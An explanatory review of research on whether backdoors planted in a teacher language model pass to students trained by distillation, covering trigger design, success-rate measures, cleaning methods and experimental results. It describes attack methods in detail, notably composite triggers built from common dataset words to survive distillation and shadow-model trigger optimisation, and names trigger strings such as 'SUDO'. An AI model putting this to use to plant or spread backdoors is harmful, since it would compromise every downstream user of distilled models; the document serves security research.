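# Whether backdoors pass from a compromised teacher model to the models distilled from it

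## What a planted trigger is and how a student model learns from a teacher

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when a particular trigger, such as an odd word or phrase, appears in its input. Knowledge distillation is a common way of building smaller models, in which a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. A student may or may not inherit a backdoor planted in its teacher. Security researchers had studied this question in image classifiers by 2021 and took it up for large language models a few years later. Their findings differ, partly because they use different distillation methods and different measures of success.

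### Backdoors and triggers

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. It writes by drawing one token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, so that the tokens of the training text become more probable. Developers first train the model on a huge body of general text (pretraining), then on a much smaller set of chosen examples (fine-tuning). The base model of a teacher or a student is the pretrained model that its developer started fine-tuning from. In backdoor experiments, this is often a finished chat model. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, while LoRA, which needs less computing power, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set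 of added ones.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave an early account of backdoors in neural networks. It describes a network that performs well on its user's test data but misbehaves on inputs with a secret property that the attacker chose, called the backdoor trigger. One of the paper's networks classified American street signs correctly, except that it classified a stop sign with a particular sticker on it as a speed limit sign.

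In a language model, the trigger is usually a piece of text. For example, a model might answer English questions in English unless the word "marigold" appears in the prompt, in which case it answers in French. Tests on ordinary questions would not reveal this behavior. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) built teachers that switch to French on a trigger, because French shares few tokens with the English text used for distillation, which makes transfer harder. The trigger need not be one fixed word. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a teacher to answer in French when the prompt contains a female name. Their training set held 226 prompts with female names and French answers, 226 with male names and English answers, and 2,057 with no name and English answers. The resulting teachers answered in French on 95.5% of the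 female-name prompts they had trained on, 95.1% of prompts with new female names, and none of the other prompts.

Harmful backdoors work the same way. The trigger might make the model refuse ordinary requests, or comply with dangerous ones it would otherwise turn down.

### Two ways to distil

In text distillation, the student trains on what the teacher wrote. The developer collects prompts, has the teacher answer them, and fine-tunes the student on the answers as if people had written them. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, introduced the method for machine translation, which is why papers also call it sequence distillation. For a prompt $x$ and a teacher's answer $y$ of $n$ tokens, the loss that training tries to make small is

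$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $p$ is the student's probability and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. The loss is small when the student gives a high probability to each token that the teacher actually produced. Kim and Rush used the best translation that a search through the teacher's candidates could find. Experiments on backdoors usually sample the answers instead.

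Logit distillation needs more access to the teacher. A logit is the raw score that a model computes for each token before it turns the scores into probabilities, and anyone who can run an open-weight model can read them. At every position the student now has to match the teacher's whole distribution $q$:

$$L_{\text{logit}} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} D_{\text{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, p_t), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, p_t) = \sum_{v \in V} q_t(v) \log \frac{q_t(v)}{p_t(v)}$$

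The sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's. It runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary $V$, weights each by the teacher's probability, and equals zero only when the two distributions agree. Some papers write the loss as a cross-entropy instead. Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that this adds only the teacher's entropy, which the student cannot change, so both forms train the student towards the same target.

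Text distillation can miss a slight trace of a backdoor that logit distillation can pick up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prompt asks for a sentence about football, and that a backdoored teacher leans very slightly towards French even without its trigger. For the first token of the answer, the teacher gives "Football" 90%, "The" 9% and the French "Le" 1%, while the student starts at 90%, 9.99% and 0.01%. Logit distillation compares the teacher's 1% with the student's 0.01% and raises "Le" a little every time this position comes up. Text distillation draws one token from the teacher. In 99 draws out of 100 that token is English, and the training step pushes "Le" very slightly down. In the other draw it is "Le", and the step pushes it up about a hundred times as hard as logit distillation would. Averaged over very many draws, the two methods push equally, but with one answer per prompt,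 "Le" is usually not drawn at all.

Temperature changes these proportions. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, the probability at temperature $T$ is

$$q(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v / T)}{\sum_{u} \exp(z_u / T)}$$

At $T = 1$ this gives the model's ordinary probabilities, and a higher $T$ flattens them. In the football example, $T = 2$ raises the teacher's "Le" from 1% to about 7%. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, proposed raising the temperature of both models during training, so that small probabilities count for more, and returning the student to $T = 1$ afterwards. They also advised multiplying the soft part of the loss by $T^2$ when a developer combines it with training on correct answers, because the higher temperature shrinks its gradients by about that factor. Samplers can use the same formula with $T$ below 1, which sharpens the probabilities.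 De Muri and colleagues generated their teachers' answers at a temperature of 0.7, which in the football example would cut "Le" from 1% to about 0.16%.

Hinton and colleagues also distilled a large network that recognises handwritten digits into a small one, leaving every example of the digit 3 out of the small network's training data. The small network still classified 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set correctly. After they raised one parameter, its learned bias for that class, it got 98.6% of them right. It could learn about 3s only from the small probability of being a 3 that the teacher had assigned to images of other digits. This shows that transfer of this kind can happen, but not that it will happen for backdoors. A 3 shares its curves with an 8 or a 2, whereas a trigger that almost never occurs in ordinary text may have nothing similar in the distillation data.

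In practice, some distillation recipes mix these two losses, and some match only the teacher's most probable tokens. The French experiment by Dubiński and colleagues matched the top 32. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calls on-policy distillation a core technique for large models. In this method, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores them, commonly with the two distributions in the KL divergence swapped. The swap matters for faint signals because it weights each token by the student's probability. With the football numbers, the full swapped loss would push on "Le" about twenty times more weakly.

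### Distilling is different from fine-tuning a copy

Text distillation is a kind of fine-tuning in which the developer trains the student on text the teacher generated. It differs from downloading the compromised teacher and fine-tuning it on one's own data, because that model already has the backdoor in its weights.

Backdoors often outlast that kind of further training. Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored American sign classifier on Swedish signs, and its accuracy still fell by 25% on average when the trigger was present. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a trigger that switches a model with 6.9 billion weights from English to German, then trained it on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor's success rate started at nearly 100% and fell only slowly. This may be because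 clean text never contains the trigger, so little in it corrects the model's response to the trigger.

Unlike the teacher's weights, the student's have never linked the trigger to the behaviour, and the student cannot learn that link if nothing in the teacher's outputs supplies it. This holds even when teacher and student are the same kind of model. De Muri and colleagues, for instance, distilled backdoored versions of the chat model Llama 2 into a clean Llama 2 of the same size. Evidence that a backdoor survives further training of the compromised weights is therefore very weak evidence about whether it passes to a student through distillation.

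The distillation data matter as well as the loss. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) put the trigger into 150 of the 3,000 prompts that their teachers answered, so the training text contained examples of the backdoor being triggered. A student that picks up the backdoor from such data may simply have learned it from those examples. Other experiments keep the trigger out of the data, so a student that still picks up the backdoor must have got it from something subtler.

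### Counting what the student inherited

The attack success rate (ASR) of a backdoored model is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model shows the planted behaviour. The false trigger rate (FTR) is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model shows that behaviour.

Suppose a researcher distils the "marigold" teacher and tests the student on 200 questions, asking each once with the word and once without. The student answers 90 questions in French with the word and 90 without it, so its ASR and FTR are both 45%. It has inherited the habit of answering in French but not the trigger, because the word makes no difference. If the FTR were 1%, the same ASR would mean that the student had inherited a weakened backdoor.

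De Muri and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes a Llama 2 teacher comply with harmful requests, then distilled that teacher into a student from a different family, Mistral. The student complied with 20.7% of requests with the trigger and 21.1% without it, so the trigger made almost no difference. Their Qwen student complied with 63.3% of requests with the trigger and 45.3% without it, even though its teacher complied with only 4.3% without it. Most of the Qwen student's compliance with triggered requests therefore reflects a general loss of refusals, and only 18 percentage points depend on the trigger.

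The FTR should also be compared with the rate in students of a clean teacher. When the same researchers distilled Llama 3 students from a clean teacher, the students gave harmful answers to about 10% of harmful requests, or about 20% when the distillation data were mathematics problems. An FTR of 15% would therefore be unremarkable in such a student, but high in the French version, where the clean rate is about zero.

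A model with a high ASR and a low FTR may still not have learned the exact trigger. Sumit and colleagues trained Qwen teachers to refuse any request that ends in the string "tq". The teachers refused 99.5% of requests with the string and 0.3% of unmodified ones, but they also refused 99.0% of requests that ended in some other two-letter string, such as "zx" or "qv". They had learned to refuse after any odd ending. Detecting this requires control strings, and Souly and colleagues test for the same thing with triggers that resemble the real one.

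Papers sometimes use similar names for different measures. Sumit and colleagues note that an older measure, the "false triggered rate", counts only how often fragments of a multi-word trigger set off the backdoor, so it is narrower than the FTR defined above. Results also depend on how researchers decide whether an answer shows the planted behaviour. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) first searched for their teachers' exact refusal sentence and found it in none of the students' answers. The students had refused in their own words, and when a second language model judged whether each answer was a refusal, the rate on triggered prompts reached 85.5% in one student.

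### Why the question matters

One released teacher can have many students. Developers already distil open models into smaller ones, as DeepSeek did with its reasoning model R1, and people who use a student may know nothing about its teacher. If backdoors pass through distillation, an attacker who compromised one popular teacher could reach the users of all its students. If they do not, distilling from an untrusted model would be much safer than running it.

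Some evidence suggests that distillation leaves planted triggers behind, because ordinary distillation data almost never contain them. De Muri and colleagues found that six existing backdoors all fell below a 6% attack success rate in the students. They argue, however, that an attacker who expects distillation can design a trigger to survive it by combining several words that are each common in the distillation data but rarely appear together. Data with no visible connection to the trigger may also transmit it, a case of what researchers call subliminal learning. When Dubiński and colleagues trained students only on their teachers' number sequences, the students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a female name and on none of the others.

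## The case that distillation leaves planted triggers behind

The main reason to expect distillation to leave a backdoor behind is that attackers want it to stay hidden. A trigger that often appeared in ordinary prompts would set off the planted behaviour in ordinary use, and someone would notice. Attackers therefore tend to build triggers from tokens that almost never occur in ordinary text. Developers also distil mostly on ordinary text, so the trigger is missing from their prompts. The teacher never shows the planted behaviour during distillation, and the student has no examples of it to copy.

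One can make this argument exact. Call a backdoor perfectly hidden if, on every input without the trigger, the teacher's probabilities $q$ equal the probabilities $q^0$ that the same model would have given without the backdoor. Let $D$ be a set of distillation prompts and answers in which the trigger never occurs. Then $q_t = q^0_t$ at every position in $D$, and so

$$L_{\text{logit}}(D; q) = L_{\text{logit}}(D; q^0)$$

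whatever the student's weights are. Every training step is the same as it would be with a clean teacher, and so is the finished student. Text distillation gives the same result, because the two teachers write any given answer with the same probability. The student then reacts to the trigger as it would have after distillation from a clean model, which usually means treating it as a stray word.

On this view, stealth and inheritance pull against each other. Suppose an attacker gave up "marigold" for a word that appears in 5% of prompts. A developer who distilled on 52,000 prompts would collect about 2,600 answers in French, which would be hard to miss. Useful abilities do not face this conflict, because they affect the teacher's answers to many ordinary prompts. Mansurov and colleagues found such a contrast in text distillation. Teachers fine-tuned on a science benchmark passed some of their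 gains to students, whereas teachers that refused at least 99% of triggered prompts produced students that refused at most 3% of them. (Logit distillation gave much higher rates, most of all with a composite trigger.)

This argument assumes that the teacher behaves perfectly normally on inputs without the trigger. But planting a backdoor by fine-tuning shifts a model's probabilities at least slightly on those inputs too, so a real teacher's ordinary answers may carry a trace of it. Experiments are needed to determine whether that trace is large enough to matter.

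### Six backdoors distilled on ordinary prompts

De Muri and colleagues tested the argument on six backdoored Llama 2 models, built by other researchers, that comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. Five came from *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark of backdoor attacks. Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr made the sixth, listed below as RLHF-p, by tampering with the human feedback that trains a chat model to refuse harmful requests.

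The team distilled each teacher into a clean Llama 2 Chat model with 7 billion weights, using logit distillation on Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions. They trained all of the student's weights for two passes over the data. They then gave teachers and students 300 harmful requests, 30 from each of ten categories, with and without the trigger. Another language model scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. The figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

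| Backdoor | Trigger | Teacher ASR | Teacher FTR | Student ASR | Student FTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | "BadMagic" | 23.3 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| MTBA | any one of "BadMagic", "OpenAI", "2024" | 10.3 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| CTBA | the same three together | 36.7 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Sleeper | "Current year: 2024" | 21.0 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| VPI | "Discussing OpenAI" | 19.3 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
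| RLHF-p | "SUDO" | 93.3 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

The original Llama 2 model complied with about 1% of the requests. In three of the six students, the trigger did not raise compliance. The largest rise, in the VPI student, was from 2% to 5%, or about nine answers in 300. De Muri and colleagues found the trigger tokens in only about 1% of Alpaca's instructions, and they attribute the failure to transfer to this rarity. In a later abstract for the ICLR conference, they write that existing attacks "largely fail to transfer" when the distillation data are benign.

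### How much the six failures prove

Five of these teachers had weak backdoors to begin with, with attack success rates of 10% to 37%. Li, Huang and colleagues had reported 82% to 88% for the same five attacks on the same size of Llama 2 chat model. Differences in scoring probably explain part of the gap. In the benchmark's own tests, even the model without a backdoor gave harmful answers to 21% of requests, compared with about 1% under the stricter scoring.

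A student can inherit little from a teacher whose backdoor is weak. The trigger raised the MTBA teacher's compliance by only 5.3 percentage points. A student that inherited half of that effect would comply with about eight more requests in 300 with the trigger than without it, which is hard to tell from chance. The VPI student may have kept part of its teacher's backdoor, since the trigger raised its compliance by 3 points, about a fifth of the teacher's 16. The BadNets and CTBA results are better evidence that distillation leaves triggers behind, because the trigger raised compliance by 21 and 31 points in those teachers and had no effect on their students.

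The RLHF-p teacher had a strong but badly hidden backdoor. It complied with 12.7% of harmful requests that did not contain its trigger, so a developer who tested it on harmful prompts would have become suspicious. It is therefore a poor model of a stealthy attack. The failed transfer is no less informative, though, because a teacher that differs more from a clean model on inputs without the trigger should pass on more.

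But this student did not inherit the general loss of refusals either. Its false trigger rate was 1.3%, close to that of the original Llama 2, and a rare trigger cannot explain that. A simpler explanation is that Alpaca consists mostly of harmless instructions, which a model answers in much the same way whether or not it has lost its refusals. A backdoor of this kind would be nearly invisible in such data even if the trigger were common. The test therefore cannot show whether the backdoor failed to transfer because the trigger was missing from the data or because the data contained too few harmful requests.

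The trigger's absence from the distillation data cannot fully explain why a backdoor fails to transfer, because a composite trigger did transfer between the same pair of models on the same data (25.3% with the trigger, 5.1% without). But this comparison does not isolate the effect of the trigger's rarity, because the composite teacher's backdoor was also far stronger, with an attack success rate of 96.3%.

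Sumit and colleagues tested strong, well-hidden teachers with a rare trigger, which the baseline lacks. The teachers gave a fixed refusal to between 96% and 100% of requests containing "tq", and to at most 2.2% of requests without it. When the researchers removed every triggered prompt from the distillation data, the students gave that refusal to at most 2.4% of triggered requests. The Qwen student with that rate also refused 1.5% of requests without the trigger. The result held for Qwen, Llama and Gemma, with the trigger at the end of the request or at a random place in it, even though half of the training loss came from matching the teacher's probabilities.

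The researchers counted only answers that began with the exact refusal sentence, so they would have missed a student that inherited the refusal but worded it differently. They leave testing for paraphrased refusals to future work.

### When the trigger gets into the data

The argument also predicts that a rare trigger will pass to the student once the distillation data shows its effect, and Sumit and colleagues found roughly this. Their Qwen student refused 7% of triggered requests when 60 of the 3,000 distillation prompts ended in the trigger, and 95% when 150 did. But when the trigger appeared at random positions, the student did not learn to distinguish it from other odd strings, even with 300 triggered prompts. It refused 34.9% of requests with the trigger, "tq", and 34.3% of those with some other odd string.

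They also trained students without a teacher, on human-written answers plus the refusal for the 150 triggered prompts. These examples alone were almost enough to plant the backdoor in the Llama and Gemma students, which refused 87% to 93% of requests when the string came at the end. The small Qwen student needed the teacher, and refused only about 10% of triggered requests without it.

A developer who relies on triggers being rare is therefore assuming that the distillation data contains too few of them to pass on the backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. If that holds for distillation, 150 prompts might be enough even in a collection of 1.5 million, where they would make up 0.01%. Sumit and colleagues could not test this, because the number and the share rose together in their experiment.

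Work on image classifiers also supports this view. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma (2025) kept the teacher clean and poisoned only the distillation images. The attack alters images so that the clean teacher assigns them to the attacker's chosen class, then adds a trigger to them. The student learned to link the trigger to that class.

Keeping the trigger out of the distillation data may still not be enough if those data are unlike what the teacher was trained on. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, trained ten image classifiers, each with a different backdoor, on a standard set of small photographs. When they distilled these teachers on 10,000 clean photographs of the same kind, no backdoor passed to the students. When they used three methods meant for developers who do not have the original data,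 between 3 and 8 of the ten backdoors passed, with attack success rates above 90%.

Two of the three methods generate artificial images by searching for inputs on which teacher and student disagree. They can disagree on images that contain the trigger, so the search can rediscover it without anyone knowing what it is. The third method trains on patches cut from a single unrelated picture, which the teacher plays no part in choosing. Those patches contained no triggers, so the signal must have come from the teacher's probabilities, which means the backdoor was not perfectly hidden on unfamiliar inputs. Ordinary instructions given to a chat model are closer to the first condition, in which nothing passed, but Hong and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and a language model may behave differently.

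### Distillation as a cleaning method

Researchers have also used distillation deliberately to remove backdoors and other unwanted behaviour. Most of these results depend on a teacher that someone has already cleaned at least in part, so they provide little evidence about whether distillation from an uncleaned teacher leaves triggers behind.

*Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) describes an early method that uses distillation to weaken backdoors in image classifiers. The backdoored model is the student. The defender makes the teacher by fine-tuning a copy of that model on a small clean sample, 5% of the training data. The original model then trains on the same sample, with an extra loss that pulls its attention maps towards the teacher's. An attention map records which parts of the image a layer responds to most strongly. Across six attacks, the average attack success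 rate fell from 99.04% to 7.22%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 83.5% to 80.83%.

The fine-tuning that produces the teacher left an attack success rate of 37.36% on its own. The teacher was therefore only partly cleaned, the distillation data were clean, and the student carried the backdoor in its own weights from the start. *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the method still left a non-negligible success rate, and proposes a variant that also matches the relations between attention maps at different layers.

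Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, studied unwanted abilities in language models rather than backdoors. Unlearning trains a model to stop showing an ability, but it often only hides the ability, so a little further training brings it back. In one experiment, they trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean text and then suppressed its Korean. Fine-tuning on Korean quickly restored it. They also distilled the suppressed model into a randomly initialized model of the same design. This student learned Korean much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model never trained on any.

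A control experiment shows why the starting weights matter. The researchers trained the original bilingual model until its outputs almost perfectly matched those of a model that had never seen Korean. It still relearned Korean quickly, while a randomly initialised student trained on the same outputs did not. The bilingual model had kept the ability in its old weights. The suppressed teacher in the first experiment also still had the ability, but little of it passed through the outputs to the new model. This is close to the rare-trigger argument about backdoors.

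Training a new model from random weights is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size and $\alpha$ sets how far the weights move from their old values. Larger values of $\alpha$ made the ability harder to recover and the repair more costly. At its strongest setting the method matched the robustness of retraining from scratch on filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computing cost. On a larger model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights, it also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 4.88% on average.

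The teachers in these experiments had either gone through unlearning or, in the control, never learned the unwanted ability. In the language experiments, the distillation data also included Korean text, so the student was trained to match the teacher's failures on it. But a developer whose teacher has a hidden backdoor doesn't know what to suppress, and the trigger never appears in the distillation data. The student is also usually a pretrained model rather than a randomly initialized one. Lee and colleagues' findings would be most useful to a developer who had already found and suppressed a backdoor and wanted to be sure that it could not easily be revived.

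One recent method does use a compromised teacher. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) deals with models that write by filling in masked positions instead of adding one token at a time. The teacher is a frozen copy of the poisoned model, and the student starts as another copy. The teacher receives a clean prompt, and the student learns to match the teacher's prediction when given the same prompt with and without the trigger. This works because a poisoned model rarely misbehaves on clean inputs, and the rare-trigger argument relies on the same fact. The defender does not need a clean model or correct answers, but must first identify the trigger to insert it.

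*DUP* (2025) also begins with detection, using the model's internal activations to pick out the poisoned samples. It then removes the backdoor by distillation into added LoRA weights. Someone who has only downloaded a teacher usually has neither the trigger nor the poisoned samples.

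## The case that a trigger can be designed to survive distillation

An attacker who expects developers to distil a teacher can design the trigger with that in mind. If the attacker makes the teacher's answers to ordinary prompts differ slightly from a clean model's, in a way that depends on part of the trigger, ordinary data will carry information about the trigger. Researchers have been trying to do this since 2021, with attacks that differ mostly in how much the attacker has to know about the student's training data.

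### Attacks on image and text classifiers

*Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2021) described the first backdoor designed to survive distillation. The attacker distils the teacher into a shadow model, which stands in for the future student, and uses the result to improve the trigger and the teacher. The backdoor then passed to image classifiers of several designs, with average success rates of 95.92% on handwritten digits, 94.79% on small photographs and 90.19% on traffic signs. When the user distilled under different conditions, the averages for digits and photographs stayed above 91%.

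A rehearsal like this should work best when the attacker has data similar to the developer's. In *INK*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who has no access to that data and so cannot put a trigger into it. They use an image's variance as the trigger, which measures how widely its pixel brightnesses spread around their average. Every photograph has some variance, so some of the developer's own images will show the trigger more strongly than others. The attacker needs to know only that the student will train on natural images. The attack is probably easier to notice, though, because a teacher that reacts to a property of ordinary images may misclassify some of them.

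Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied the shadow-model approach to text in *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation*. Citing Ge and colleagues, they assume that the user distils on the same datasets as the attacker, into a student of the same general type. Their trigger consists of words already associated with the class the attacker wants, which they chose using feedback from the shadow model. The teachers were a BERT model with 340 million weights, a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion and an OPT model with 6.7 billion, all trained as classifiers on tasks such as judging whether a review is positive or whether a news item about Covid is fake.

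Each teacher had three smaller students, tested on five tasks. On triggered inputs, the students chose the attacker's class between 60% and almost 100% of the time, averaging about 83% over the 45 combinations. Ordinary triggers did much worse. On customer reviews, their success rate fell from 100% in the teacher to below 20% in the students. This agrees with the later results on rare triggers in chat models.

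Part of that 83% was probably not inherited, however. Cheng and colleagues report that their trigger also works when the teacher is clean. When they had the student learn more from the teacher and less from the correct labels, the success rate rose from about 50% to 90%, so the trigger words seem to have worked on about half of the inputs with little help from the teacher. A search for words that fool the shadow model may find words that fool any classifier trained on the same task. Such words are adversarial inputs, which exploit weaknesses that clean models also have.

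*BackWeak* (2025) raises the same concern about triggers for image classifiers and urges researchers to check for adversarial effects. Its own attack uses no shadow model. The attacker fine-tunes a clean teacher with a weak trigger at a very small learning rate, and the backdoor still passes reliably to students of different designs. A backdoor therefore does not seem to need a trigger optimised against a stand-in student to survive distillation.

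These results do not carry over easily to chat models. A classifier assigns a probability to each of a few classes on every input, so the student always learns to match the teacher's probability for the attacker's class. A chat model's planted behaviour, however, may be one of very many ways to continue a text. The assumption that the attacker and user share a dataset is also more reasonable for a review classifier than for a general assistant.

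### How common words can carry a rare trigger

De Muri and colleagues' method, T-MTB, relies on a guess about the distillation data instead of a shadow model. Developers often distil on popular public datasets, so an attacker can anticipate which words the prompts will contain. T-MTB builds a composite trigger from such words, and the teacher shows the planted behaviour when all of them are present. A teacher trained this way will usually also react slightly to each word alone, and thousands of ordinary prompts contain one of them.

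A simple model with invented numbers shows how such slight reactions could add up. Let $P(b \mid x)$ be the probability that the teacher shows the planted behaviour $b$ on prompt $x$, and suppose that each trigger word $w_i$ in the prompt adds a fixed amount $c_i$ to the log-odds:

$$\log \frac{P(b \mid x)}{1 - P(b \mid x)} = a + \sum_{i=1}^{3} c_i\,[w_i \in x]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the word is in the prompt and 0 otherwise. With $a = -7$ and every $c_i = 3$, the teacher shows the behaviour on 0.09% of prompts with none of the words, 1.8% with one, 27% with two and 88% with all three. A student that learned the full effect of each word from one-word prompts would also reach 88% on the whole trigger, even if its training data never contained all three words together. It would reach only 62% if it learned $c_i = 2.5$, and 27% if it learned $c_i = 2$, so a small shortfall in each word's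 effect can greatly reduce the attack success rate. Real models may not add the effects of words in this way.

This account also requires the teacher to react to each word in the same direction every time. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) reports a similar condition for distillation in which the student writes the answers. How sharply the student learns to separate triggered from clean inputs depends on how large the teacher's probability differences are and whether they align consistently with the trigger.

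### Results on four distillation datasets

In their main experiments, De Muri and colleagues used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights as the teacher and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion as the student. They planted two kinds of backdoor in separate teachers, one that made the teacher comply with harmful requests and one that made it answer in French. They distilled each teacher on four datasets: Alpaca's 52,000 instructions, 50,000 conversations shared by ChatGPT users (ShareGPT), 20,000 coding tasks and 25,000 mathematics problems. They tested the first backdoor on the same 300 harmful requests as before, and the second on 500 prompts from real ChatGPT users.

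The table gives the results, as percentages, when the attacker chose the trigger words for Alpaca alone. The teachers' attack success rates were 99.0% for harmful requests and 92.1% for French.

| Distillation data | Harmful: ASR | Harmful: FTR | Harmful: student of a clean teacher | French: ASR | French: FTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 23.9 | 1.9 | 10.0 | 62.8 | 1.9 |
| ShareGPT | 7.8 | 2.2 | 9.0 | 13.4 | 3.5 |
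| Code | 8.9 | 2.3 | 9.0 | 50.2 | 1.9 |
| Mathematics | 24.0 | 15.8 | 20.0 | 10.6 | 0.2 |

The trigger made a difference in every row, including the three datasets that the attacker had not anticipated. In the French test, students of a clean teacher answered in French about 0% of the time, so the higher rates can only come from the backdoored teacher. On Alpaca, the student answered in French on 62.8% of prompts with the trigger and 1.9% without it, which is the clearest evidence that ordinary data can transmit a composite trigger.

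The harmful-request results are weaker. On ShareGPT and code, the trigger roughly quadrupled the student's compliance, but only to 7.8% and 8.9%, slightly below the 9.0% of a student distilled from a clean teacher. The backdoored teacher had also been trained to refuse harmful requests that lacked the trigger, so without it the teacher and its students refused more often than the clean model, and adding the trigger only cancelled those extra refusals.

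The difference between the two tests fits the explanation based on slight reactions. A pull towards French can show up in the response to almost any prompt, whereas responses to mostly harmless instructions contain little information about a teacher's refusals. Some signal still reached the student, perhaps because a teacher that leans towards compliance also begins its answers to harmless instructions more eagerly.

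An attacker can prepare for several datasets at once by adding trigger words for each. With words for Alpaca, ShareGPT and code, the student distilled on ShareGPT complied with 59.9% of harmful requests with the trigger and 6.4% without it. The French backdoor reached 67.9% on the same data. Part of this rise may come from the test, because the researchers inserted every word in the attacker's pool into each test prompt, and the pool grows with each added dataset. Preparing for more datasets also weakened the French backdoor on Alpaca, where the student's rate fell from 62.8% to 31.1% with three datasets and 12.9% with four.

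### Testing the explanation

De Muri and colleagues tested their explanation by varying how many of the prompts contained a trigger word. They first distilled on only the Alpaca instructions that contained none of the three words, then added the rest back in steps. The student's attack success rate rose as they added more of these instructions, in both the harmful-request test and the French test.

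A more detailed version separated the effects of one, two and three words. It added the prompts with all three words first, then those with two, then those with one. Most of the transfer came from the one-word prompts, which are by far the most numerous.

That order matters because the full trigger does occur in Alpaca. Each of the three words occurs in roughly 3,800 to 5,400 of its instructions, and all three occur together in 128. Sumit and colleagues found that 150 triggered examples could be enough to teach a student a backdoor, although those made up 5% of their data and the 128 make up only 0.25%. If the full-trigger prompts had caused most of the transfer, the success rate would have risen mainly when they were added. In the ShareGPT and code data, the words the researchers chose for those sets never occurred together, and transfer was still strong when the attacker had anticipated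 the right dataset.

The test's one confound is that adding prompts back also enlarged the training set. This is unlikely to explain much, because the harmful-request student's attack success rate was still 23.9% when it trained for two passes over the data instead of four.

In the harmful-request test on Alpaca, a single-word trigger passed only weakly to the student. This fits the explanation less well, because if common words carry the signal, a single common word that triggers the whole backdoor should carry it best. Enlarging the pool of trigger words raised the backdoor's success rate in the student, which suggests that the number of different words matters as well as how often they occur.

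How much of the backdoor a student inherits also depends on how its developer trains it. When De Muri and colleagues trained the harmful-request student with LoRA, the backdoor's success rate ranged from 11.0% to 48.2% across settings and was highest at the highest learning rate. The student's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely changed. When they trained all the weights at a high learning rate, the success rate reached 78.9%, but the MMLU score fell from 60% to 38%, and the student also complied with 18.0% of harmful requests without the trigger. A developer would notice this damage, but would have no similar reason to reject the LoRA student at 48.2%.

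### Other model families and the loss of refusals

The researchers repeated the experiment with a Qwen2.5 teacher of 7 billion weights and a student of 3 billion. In the harmful-request test, this student complied with 63.3% of requests with the trigger and 45.3% without it, so most of what passed to it was the general loss of refusals already described. A developer could find that loss by sending the student harmful requests without the trigger. Testing a Qwen student of a clean teacher would show whether distillation alone had caused it.

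Training settings can also make the backdoor less dependent on its trigger in Llama. When De Muri and colleagues cut the Llama 3 student's learning rate to a quarter of its usual value, its attack success rate rose from 23.9% to 39.9%, but its false trigger rate rose from 2.0% to 31.6%. The gap between the two rates, which is the part of the attack's success that depends on the trigger, fell from about 22 percentage points to about 8.

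The French test avoids this problem. The Qwen student answered in French on 49.7% of prompts with the trigger and 1.7% without it. The backdoor also passed from Llama 2 to a Mistral student in this test, although the same pair showed almost no trigger-dependent transfer with harmful requests. The French result is the better evidence that a trigger can survive distillation. However, answering in French is harmless, and how strongly it transfers does not predict how well a harmful behaviour would.

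### How well the teacher hides the trigger

A composite trigger is useful to an attacker only if the teacher behaves normally in ordinary use. The French teacher prepared for Alpaca answered 4.4% of real users' prompts without the trigger in French, compared with 0.2% for the clean model. If the rate were the same on Alpaca, about 2,300 of the 52,000 answers a developer collected would be in French. The true number may be much lower, since the attacker's training data included 40,000 Alpaca examples. On the 128 prompts that contain the whole trigger, the teacher would still give about 118 French answers at its usual success rate.

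A student could also learn the backdoor from complete French replies to prompts with one or two trigger words, without relying on small probabilities. Both routes start from the teacher's partial reactions to common words, but a developer can see and delete the French replies. Removing all of them and distilling again would show how much of the 62.8% depended on them.

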